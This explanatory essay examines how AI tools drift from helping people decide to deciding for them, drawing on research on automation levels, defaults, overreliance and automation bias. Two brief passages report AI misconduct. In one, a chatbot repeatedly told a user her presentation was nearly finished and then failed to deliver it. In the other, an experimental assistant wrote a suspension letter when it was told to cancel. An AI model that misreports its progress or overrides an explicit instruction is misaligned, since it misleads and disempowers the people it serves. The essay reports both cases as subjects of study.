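# How AI tools built to empower people drift into deciding for them

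## Amplification, substitution and dependence defined

Drift is a gradual change in which an AI tool that helped people carry out their own choices starts making those choices for them, or becomes hard to do without, though nobody decided on the change as a whole. Companies offer route planners, social media feeds, writing assistants and chatbots as aids that leave the user in charge, and they describe newer AI agents, which shop, book and write code, in much the same way. People who worry about "losing control" to such tools can mean several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

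A person stands to lose agency, the capacity to form their own aims and judgments and to act on them effectively. A tool can strengthen one half of that capacity while weakening the other. For example, a chatbot that drafts a persuasive letter to the council helps its user act, but if it also supplied the opinion in the letter, the user has acted effectively on a judgment that was not entirely their own.

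Feeling capable is different again. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) define agency only by its outward part, the ability to take meaningful action in the world. In a Google-funded study, they followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries and two-hour interviews. Participants most often said that chatbots had made them more able to shape their lives. One business owner kept using her chatbot even after it had repeatedly told her that an investor presentation was nearly finished and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. Beacock and colleagues caution that some of these gains may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later. Their participants were few and unusually keen, so the interviews can't show how common either problem is.

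A tool amplifies when it increases what a person can do while the person still sets the aim and makes the choices that matter to them. It substitutes when it makes a choice or judgment that the person used to make. Substitution is narrower than automation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to carry out. A dishwasher, for example, automates scrubbing but takes over hardly any judgment.

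Dependence is a state in which doing without the tool has become difficult or impossible for the person. Substitution and dependence can each occur without the other. A taxi ride involves substitution without dependence, because the driver picks the route for the passenger, who can still walk or drive just as well the next day. A short-sighted bus driver depends on spectacles to do the job, but they don't substitute for the driver's judgment. They increase what the driver can do.

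The taxi also shows that a tool or service can amplify and substitute at once. The passenger chooses the destination and gets there faster, while someone else chooses the route. Most passengers don't care about the route, but one who wanted to go along the river has lost a choice that mattered. Whether a tool has replaced a choice is a question of fact, but examining the tool alone can't show whether the loss matters, because that depends on what the person cares about.

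Dependence is harder to interpret when someone performs badly without a tool. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that the person may have changed through using the tool, or may simply be missing a useful resource. A bus driver who can't read road signs without spectacles has not been damaged by wearing them. To show that a tool has eroded an ability, a researcher has to compare its users with similar people who had a different history with the tool, because taking it away doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

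### Language models, chatbots and agents

Much of what follows concerns three kinds of software, each built on the one before. A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting one fragment after another. Developers turn the model into a chatbot by training it further to answer requests usefully and adding a conversation window. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the common training method, in which people compare possible answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and those predictions steer the chatbot's further training. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as files, browsers or payment services. For example, a chatbot can recommend a hotel, and an agent can also pay for it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang,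 Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in its surroundings, reasons about them with some autonomy and acts toward goals that the user has specified.

### One trip, five stages

Joan, a hypothetical traveller, wants a week somewhere warm in November for under €900 and hates leaving at dawn. The same travel tool could serve her in five ways.

| What the tool does | Who sets the aim | Who generates the options | Who chooses | Who could still reverse the choice |
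|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | Joan | Joan, using facts from the tool | Joan | Joan, freely |
| Ranks options | Joan | The tool | Joan, from the tool's list | Joan, freely |
| Preselects one option | Joan | The tool | Joan, by confirming the tool's pick | Joan, freely until she confirms, then on the seller's terms |
| Books unless stopped | Joan, in a standing instruction | The tool | The tool, if Joan does nothing | Joan, freely if she notices in time, then on the seller's terms |
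| Books without asking | Joan, some time ago; the tool infers the rest | The tool | The tool | Joan, only afterwards and on the seller's terms |

When the tool only answers questions, Joan thinks of Málaga herself and asks how warm it gets and whether a train runs from the airport. A wrong answer could mislead her, but the tool hasn't made any choices for her.

Substitution begins when the tool ranks the options, two stages before it can book anything without Joan's approval. Hundreds of combinations of flight and hotel would fit her request, and she reads perhaps the first six. She chooses freely among those, but the tool has in effect rejected the rest by weighing price, comfort and departure time, which Joan used to do herself. It's a mild case, and many travellers would be glad to be rid of the chore.

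With preselection, a flight and a hotel are already ticked and Joan has only to confirm. She still makes the last click, but that protects her less than it seems to. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) ran an experiment with 360 participants in which an assistant departed from an instruction because of what it had inferred from earlier conversations. In one version the instruction was to cancel, and the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended. Three quarters of the participants sent that letter when they could have declined to, including 11 who gave cancellation as their final intention. Those 11 are the clearest cases, since some of the others may have decided they preferred to suspend.

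Once the tool books trips unless the user stops it, it treats silence as consent. Joan gets a message that it will book her trip to Málaga at six the next evening. She works a double shift and doesn't respond, so the tool books it. She could have stopped it, but only by paying attention before the deadline, which the earlier stages never required.

At the last stage, the person begins to lose control even of the aim. Joan once asked for a sunny trip in November. The tool's records show that she went and rated the hotel well, so a year later it books another trip, although this time she would rather stay with her sister. She can cancel for a fee if she reads the confirmation.

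Products are already moving in this direction. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reported in September that the agent can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Travellers are warier, going by the surveys in Realtid's *AI ska boka om ditt flyg* (2026), a Swedish news report. The airline association IATA asked more than 10,000 travellers and found that 49% had used AI to plan a trip. In Booking.com's own survey of some 37,000 people, 89% wanted AI's help with future planning, but only 12% were comfortable with AI making decisions independently. Most respondents would welcome a tool at the top of the table and refuse one at the bottom, though what they accept when they are actually booking may differ.

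### Levels of automation

Engineers were drawing up ladders like this one long before chatbots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and proposed ten levels running from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale the wording that later writers mostly use:

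- At level 1 the computer gives no help.
- At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of alternatives, then a few, then one.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
- At level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
- At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the human hears about it always, then on request, then only if the computer so determines.
- At level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

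Ranking Joan's options is at levels 2 and 3, preselecting one is at levels 4 and 5, and booking unless she stops it is at level 6. Booking without asking her is at level 7 or higher, depending on whether she gets a confirmation.

Answering questions doesn't fit on the scale, because it helps with something other than the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by splitting human work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree. When Joan asks about the weather in Málaga, she hands over most of the information gathering but none of the decision. A tool that gathers all of her information can still do a lot to shape a decision that remains entirely hers, an influence that a single scale hides. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes human activity as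 well as replacing it. Once the tool books unless she stops it, Joan has gone from planner to supervisor, and supervising is a separate skill that she may not have.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) adapts the ladder to AI agents by defining each level by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five roles to sort companies' in-house agents by risk. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to work without user involvement, and they argue that this decision is separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step. The same model could therefore fill all five rows of Joan's table, and the people who configure the product determine which row she ends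 up in.

Evidence from real failures is consistent with this. Wang and colleagues examined 695 documented incidents with AI agents and concluded that what people could know, stop or undo depended heavily on how much the agent did between points of human involvement. Lower autonomy did not guarantee safety, because all 12 types of failure they identified occurred at both low and high autonomy. Their cases come from public databases of reported incidents, which can show that a failure happens but not how often.

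None of these scales measures dependence. Joan could spend ten years letting the tool book trips without asking her and lose nothing she cares about, as long as she can still plan a trip in an evening when she wants to. Another traveller might only ever ask the tool questions, yet be helpless in a strange city when their phone dies.

### Drift and its neighbours

Joan might reach the last stage in three steps. A hotel sells out while she is comparing prices, so she lets the tool hold rooms for her. Two holds expire before she confirms them, so she saves her card and switches on booking unless stopped. Then an update makes booking without asking the default for returning customers, and she leaves it on. Each step has a sensible reason, but neither Joan nor anyone at the company ever considers whether a travel app should decide where she spends her holidays. This kind of drift can happen without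 anyone acting in bad faith.

Manipulation requires a manipulator, or at least a design that works by getting around a person's judgment. A false countdown on a fare is manipulation even if it works only once and changes nothing afterwards. Drift can happen with an honest tool that gives good advice, and the good advice arguably contributes to it. The two can also occur together, as when a company notices that its customers are drifting and deliberately encourages it.

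Openly chosen automation can look identical to drift from outside. Suppose Joan instructs the tool to buy her a train ticket to her mother's every month, the cheapest after nine o'clock. From then on it will buy without asking, which ranks as high on Sheridan and Verplank's scale as the unwanted trip to Málaga. The difference is that she considered the whole arrangement and decided on it, which is enough for agency. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about permanent loss of human control, says that people can keep meaningful agency without supervising every action, and that neither dependence nor a temporary handover counts as losing it.

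Nearly every useful technology also brings about ordinary behaviour change. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who use satellite positioning and can no longer navigate by the stars. On this account, they have lost a skill but are no less empowered, because they did not need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. The example is persuasive partly because it is an easy case, since few people ever steered by the stars and hardly anyone's sense of self depended on it. Relying on AI to work out what one thinks about a quarrel with a friend is a harder case, and it helps to ask whether the person would approve of that reliance if they understood it and thought it over.

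Researchers have studied four drivers that could move a person from one stage to the next. The first is the default, the outcome that follows if the person does nothing. The second is unchecked trust, when people stop looking closely at a tool that is usually right. The third is skill loss, which comes from lack of practice once a tool does the task. The fourth is optimization for engagement, the tuning of a product to increase clicks, viewing time or return visits. These drivers act at very different speeds. A default can settle a choice in one evening, while a skill may take months or years to fade, and the person may not notice the loss until the tool is unavailable.

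## Default effects: why a suggestion tends to become the decision

A default is the outcome that follows if a person does nothing. It is easy to confuse with a recommendation, an anchor or a mandate. Suppose a new employee gets a pension form. If the company will pay 3% of her salary into a fund unless she writes in another figure, 3% is a default. If someone in the personnel office tells her that 3% is sensible, that's a recommendation, and nothing happens until she acts on it. If the form gives 3% as an example and she writes 4% instead of the 8% she would otherwise have chosen, the 3% is an anchor, a figure that pulls her own estimate toward it even though she rejects it. If the law requires 3% whatever she writes, it's a mandate.

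By this definition, most AI output is a recommendation. When a chatbot names a hotel, it books nothing if the user doesn't respond. Joan's travel tool sets a true default only when it books unless she stops it. The preselected flight is a hybrid, because Joan gets no flight if she does nothing, but once she presses the button she gets whichever flight the tool had ticked. The easier it is to accept a recommendation than to do anything else, the more it works like a default, so research on defaults is a good place to look for what happens next.

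### Why people keep the default

Psychologists have proposed three mechanisms for default effects, which *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease means that keeping the default takes no effort, while changing it takes at least a click and sometimes much more. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement.

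Endorsement means that people read the default as advice from whoever set it. An employee may assume that the company picked 3% because somebody competent worked it out. This effect weakens when people distrust whoever set the default.

Endowment means people treat the default as what they already have and judge the alternatives against it. They tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so an alternative has to be clearly better before they choose it. An employee whose pension contribution starts at 3% sees a move to 6% as a cut in her take-home pay, whereas one who starts at 6% sees a move to 3% as a cut in her pension.

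The best-known field evidence comes from pensions. In 2001 the economist Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, a pay executive, published a study of a US employer that had begun to enrol new staff in its retirement savings plan automatically. Staff could still leave the plan or change the terms. According to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new hires. Many of them also kept the employer's default contribution rate and investment fund.

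Two years later Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested the effect on organ donation. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group learned that residents were not donors unless they signed up, another learned that residents were donors unless they objected, and a third had to choose with no default. Switching took only a click, yet 42% of the first group agreed to be donors, compared with 82% of the second and 79% of the third. Ease can't explain much of the gap between the first two groups, which leaves endorsement and endowment as possible explanations.

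Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Where people had to opt in, between 4% and 28% had consented. Where they had to opt out, at least 86% counted as consenting. The rate was 12% in Germany and 99.98% in neighbouring Austria. The Austrian figure includes everyone who had never thought about the question, so it shows only that few people objected.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 participants, from studies that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations; researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In yes-or-no choices, the default changed the decisions of an average of 27 people in 100. Results varied greatly. Forty-six of the 58 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed the opposite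 effect. Defaults had stronger effects on consumer choices and weaker effects on environmental ones.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each mechanism, to see which ones mattered. Defaults worked better where the design suggested endorsement or endowment. Ease made no detectable difference. Although companies vary how hard it is to switch all the time, hardly any of the studies did, so Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into this result.

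Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open, and researchers disagree sharply about how well nudges work. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average effect size of 0.43. That average will be too high if studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, a problem called publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a statistical correction for the missing studies, and the average fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used another correction and got −0.01.

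Those averages combine defaults with reminders, labels and many other kinds of nudge. Maier and colleagues found strong evidence that nudges that only supply information have no average effect. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was about evenly balanced between an effect and no effect. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for this group was 0.23, and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

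Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes both corrections because they assume that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centered near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, the corrections imply that many failures went unpublished. The published results alone can't show whether this is right or whether most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire.

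Jachimowicz and colleagues checked the research on defaults for publication bias and found, if anything, that large effects were missing from the published studies. They advise caution about that finding too, because such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as these did. The figure of 0.68 may well be too high, but publication bias seems unlikely to explain a result like the pension one, where participation more than doubled. Some defaults probably settle most people's choices while others have little effect, and only testing a particular default can show which kind it is.

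### Whether the default settles what happens

Opt-out rules raise actual organ donations much less than they raise registration. Using data from 1991 to 2001 and adjusting for differences such as religion and hospital infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 deceased donors per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in. That is an increase of 16%, while the same rules raised registered consent by about 60 percentage points.

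Later evidence that opt-out rules increase donation is weaker still. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in throughout. Following countries through a switch is a better test than comparing Germany with Austria, which differ in more than their donor law. The number of deceased donors rose by 7% on average, which could have been due to chance. The number of living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 29%. In surveys and experiments, people facing an opt-out rule were more likely to believe that there were already enough organs, which would explain why fewer came forward.

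*Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened after England and the Netherlands both switched to opt-out donation in 2020. In England, the share of families who agreed to donation when staff approached them fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. An official evaluation concluded that the law was unlikely to be the cause, and public opinion of the health service had collapsed over the same period. The Dutch government asked every adult to register a decision and recorded those who didn't answer as having "no objection". In both countries, families refused more than half the time when their only guide was the relative's silence. Among potential donors in Dutch intensive care units, the share registered as refusing rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025, so it seems that many people who had never registered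 did not support donating their organs.

Organ donation also depends on infrastructure. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) treats presumed consent as one factor among many and urges investment in the hospital services that recover and transplant organs. According to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, Spain had 46.7 donors per million people in 2022 under a law much like England's, while England is still far behind.

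Evidence from the donor register therefore understates how much defaults can matter elsewhere. Relatives can reopen the question of organ donation in a bedside conversation, and they often do. When Joan's tool books a flight, or a phone keeps the privacy settings it came with, nobody has that role, so the default is much closer to being the final decision.

### When checking pays

None of this requires people to be lazy or gullible. A user who weighs costs sensibly can end up accepting every suggestion, as a simple model shows. Let *p* be the chance that a suggestion is wrong for this user, *L* the loss if it is wrong and she follows it, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

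*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a commuter's route planner suggests a connection every morning. Checking it against the operator's notices takes one minute (*c* = 1), and following a wrong suggestion wastes forty (*L* = 40). If the planner is wrong 10% of the time, she loses an average of 4 minutes a trip by skipping the check, so she should check every time. If it's wrong 2% of the time, she loses an average of only 0.8 minutes, less than the check takes, so she should never check. The tipping point is an error rate of *c*/*L*, or 2.5%.

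| Chance a suggestion is wrong | Minutes lost per 100 trips if she never checks | Minutes spent per 100 trips if she always checks | What she does | Wrong suggestions she follows per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 100 | Checks every time | 0 |
| 3% | 120 | 100 | Checks every time | 0 |
| 2% | 80 | 100 | Never checks | 2 |
| 1% | 40 | 100 | Never checks | 1 |

The better planner leaves her better off. Its error rate is 2%, a fifth of the worse planner's. She loses 80 minutes in a hundred trips to its bad suggestions, less than the 100 minutes she spent checking the worse planner's. But she has gone from checking every suggestion to checking none, so she now follows two bad ones instead of zero. Although she could defend each acceptance, the planner in effect makes the whole decision.

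In the model, checking catches every error. If it catches only half, the benefit of checking halves and the tipping point doubles to 5%, so she should stop checking sooner. She also needs to know *p* for her own journeys. A planner that is wrong for 2% of passengers may be wrong 10% of the time for someone in a wheelchair, because lifts break down. If she relies on the planner's general reputation, she will stop checking when she should continue.

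Joan would soon find out if a suggested train was wrong, because she would miss her connection. Mistakes in matters of taste and value are rarely so easy to notice. If she takes the hotel at the top of the list, she never sees the one she would have loved. If a user lets a chatbot choose which charity gets her money, or how to word a letter to a grieving friend, nothing later will show her that she would have chosen differently. Her estimate of *p* then depends on how confident or fluent the suggestion sounds, and she can't quantify *L* either.

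Checking a tool's suggestions is also how a user learns about its errors. Once she stops, the tool can get worse for her without her noticing, perhaps because an update favours hotels that pay a commission. Checking also takes effort when the choice depends on her values, because she has to work out what she wants while comparing everything with the suggestion already in front of her.

The calculation leaves out the value of staying in practice and of having made the choice oneself. It also assumes that users weigh the odds correctly, whereas people with automation bias follow a cue even when checking would be worth the effort.

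### AI advice and "I don't know"

People who are unsure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested in July whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. Some could get advice from a language model. The researchers picked questions that this model nearly always got wrong, because following good advice is sensible and wouldn't show whether people were deferring without good reason.

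In the first four experiments participants chose whether to see the advice, but in the last one it appeared automatically beside each question. Some groups also gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | How advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
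|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Access to the model made people almost entirely unwilling to say "I don't know", and it made little difference whether they asked for the advice or it was already displayed. The advice was only a recommendation, and participants still had to type in an answer. Leaving the box empty would have been less work, so ease can hardly explain the effect.

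Across the groups with no money at stake, participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out in favor of the AI's. Their confidence, which the researchers measured only in experiment 2, averaged 29.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. If those ratings are anything like estimates of being right, participants with AI greatly overestimated their chances.

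Having money at stake helped a little. In experiment 2, people with money at stake asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions, down from 5.4, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%. In the last experiment, accuracy with AI rose from 7% to 14%. AI and money affected people's willingness to decline more or less separately, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would blunt the effect of money. People who saw advice still did badly. Under the last experiment's payment rule, they would have lost an average of between 6 and 7 cents a question, compared with less than 1 cent for people without advice.

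The experiments are seriously limited because the advice was almost always wrong, the questions were all of one odd kind, and the stakes were pennies. Nobody yet knows whether people would give up saying "I don't know" as completely for a tool that is usually right, though doing so would then often be reasonable. The results do undermine the idea that users start from a sound estimate of *p* and relax only as a tool proves reliable, since these participants relaxed straight away.

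### The case for good defaults

A good default frees people to spend their time on things that matter more to them than weighing every setting. Some of the evidence supports this. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, people who had to choose without a default agreed to be organ donors almost as often as people who were donors unless they objected. The opt-out rule mostly gave people what they would have chosen anyway, while the opt-in rule hindered them. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a research review from October 2026, reports that a person's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. An employee who always meant to join the pension plan but kept putting it off has no reason to resent automatic enrolment.

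She may have reason to resent the contribution rate. According to Chicago Booth, many employees who stayed at the default rate saved too little to get their employer's full matching contribution, and the default fund could leave them with lower long-term returns. The default was good at getting people into the plan but often set a poor savings rate, and those who accepted it had no easy way to tell that it did one job well and the other badly. Whether a default is good depends on *p* and *L* for each person, but a company that sets one for everybody usually bases it on an average customer or on its own revenue.

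The defence of defaults works best for something like double-sided printing, where most people want the same thing, mistakes do little harm and a wrong setting is obvious as soon as the page comes out. It works less well for a pension contribution rate, where a mistake might go unnoticed for thirty years. It also assumes that people spend the attention they save on decisions they make themselves. If a tool offers decent suggestions for those decisions too, people will accept them for the same reason, to save attention.

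One way to keep the convenience is to choose the default deliberately, as Joan did when she arranged the monthly train ticket to her mother's. Arranging it took longer than accepting one suggestion, but far less time than choosing a train every month. She will have to remember to change it if her mother moves.

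## Overreliance: why people stop checking a tool that is usually right

Overreliance means following a tool's output when checking it or deciding alone would have served the person better. A commuter who never checks her route planner may still be making a sensible choice. Psychologists developed the idea of automation bias to explain mistakes such as a pilot shutting down a healthy engine because of a false warning. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, used the term for errors that people make when they treat an automated cue as a substitute for looking for information and weighing it. Complacency is a related failure, in which people don't watch a system closely enough because it seems to be working. Some writers merge these ideas. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for example, defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated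 system.

Experimenters usually sort reliance into four cases.

| | The person follows the tool | The person doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool is right** | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| **The tool is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a set of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, counts following the AI when it is incorrect as overreliance. This is easy to count in a laboratory, but it means judging each decision by its outcome. A commuter whose trip planner is wrong on 2% of trips is right never to check it, yet by this measure she overrelies on it on two of every 100 trips. Luck can also make bad reliance look good, as when someone follows an unreliable chatbot's share tip and makes money.

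To tell overreliance from rational trust, a researcher has to know how often the tool is wrong, how much effort a check takes and what the person could have noticed at the time. The classic experiment on automation bias dealt with this by giving participants an easy check and telling them all that it was infallible.

### Missing what the computer misses

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep the aircraft on a moving target while watching a map and gauges and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. They could check the aid by looking at another part of the same screen.

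The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Missing an event because the aid hasn't flagged it is an omission error. The aid also gave six false prompts, and the students followed 65% of them. Following a prompt without checking it, or despite contrary evidence, is a commission error. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, only one student resisted all six false prompts, while 23% followed every one.

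Students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. Those who had the aid underestimated it, guessing that it caught 81% of events when it caught 94%. They relied on it more than they trusted it, which suggests that warning people about a tool's flaws won't necessarily make them check it. Students who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

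The students had to divide their attention, as people do in most real work. The joystick needed constant attention, so the gauges were the obvious thing to neglect once a computer seemed to be monitoring them. Yet the students with the aid didn't steer any better.

Professional pilots did no better with a false alarm. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots had been reminded beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but almost all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

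Skitka's group then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each prompt or telling students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced the average number of false prompts students followed to 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. It did not reduce omission errors, in which students missed problems the tool hadn't flagged, perhaps because they had no prompt to check.

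### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Sixteen years before that experiment, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued that automation makes the remaining human work harder. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing mainly about industrial plants, where a computer runs the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
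2. People are bad at watching. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.
3. Taking over requires a picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has only been monitoring has to act quickly on very little information.
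4. Taking over also requires skills that fade without practice. Yet the operator has to take over just when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal running does.
5. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator. The operator therefore can't properly check its decisions, only judge whether they seem acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

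A system becomes even harder to monitor as it gets more reliable. If it fails once in 1,000 hours, an operator working eight-hour shifts sees a failure about once in 125 shifts. If engineers make it ten times as reliable, she sees one in 1,250 shifts, or more than five years of work. Almost all her checks in that time find nothing, and few people would keep making them.

Some of the argument applies only where a person has to step in fast. Bainbridge accepted that a process should shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can take their time, so they don't need an operator's reflexes. But time doesn't solve the problem of checking an answer that goes beyond the user's own knowledge. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her lease because she can't understand it will struggle to tell whether the answer is right.

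An aircraft can't stop in flight when its autopilot disconnects, so the pilots have to take over immediately. The best-known case of this handover failing is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain was on a rest break. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, a condition called a stall. Although the speed readings recovered within about a minute of failing, the plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

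French investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew never diagnosed the stall, and that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. That fits Bainbridge's account of an operator who lacks both an understanding of the situation and practice at manual control. The stall warning also contributed, because it stopped when the measured speed fell very low and returned when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action.

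### Drivers after a month

Partly automated cars rely on drivers with no special training to monitor them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers' attention changes as they get used to these systems. In *Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, 20 volunteers drove either a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90. They had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and some also had Volvo's Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they took their hands off the wheel, used a phone or operated the car's electronics.

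At first, drivers were about equally attentive with and without automation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). That ratio is less dramatic than it sounds, because people rarely let go of the wheel when they are steering.

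A later study with three new groups of nine or ten drivers found a less consistent pattern. Some became more distracted over the month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes one group that didn't, but its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system, from start to finish. So attention doesn't always decline gradually, and some people may stop watching almost as soon as they can.

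Carmakers try to prevent this by having cars remind drivers to pay attention. The Colorado Department of Transportation quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, warning that if drivers learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will just nudge the wheel. Bainbridge had similarly pointed out that operators required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

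These studies are small, and they measured distraction rather than crashes. Glancing at a phone on an empty motorway may do no harm, and a driver who does it only there could be relying on the car sensibly. But she can't learn from a month of uneventful driving how the system behaves when the lane markings disappear.

### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Pilots and drivers who fail to check a tool are at risk from its mistakes too, but in Polish job centres the consequences fell on the unemployed people rather than the staff. Between 2014 and 2019, software there sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The Berlin internet institute HIIG describes a computer-based interview whose question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 preset answers. The software put 65% of people in the second profile, which gave the widest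 access to help, and 33% in the third, which gave very little.

The profile was officially advice, and clerks could change it. They accepted it in 99.4% of cases.

Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the software failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis. Proven accuracy therefore can't explain the clerks' compliance.

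Clerks in the Polish case rarely overrode the algorithm, and automation bias was not the only reason. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which used interviews, documents and statistics, found that the clerks were critical of the algorithm but were discouraged from correcting it by ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, management and working conditions. *How Context Matters*, which also draws on the Polish case, argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on people's mental limits and neglected this kind of pressure. A clerk who thinks the computer is wrong but has a queue outside and a manager watching the figures will accept the same profile as a clerk who trusts it.

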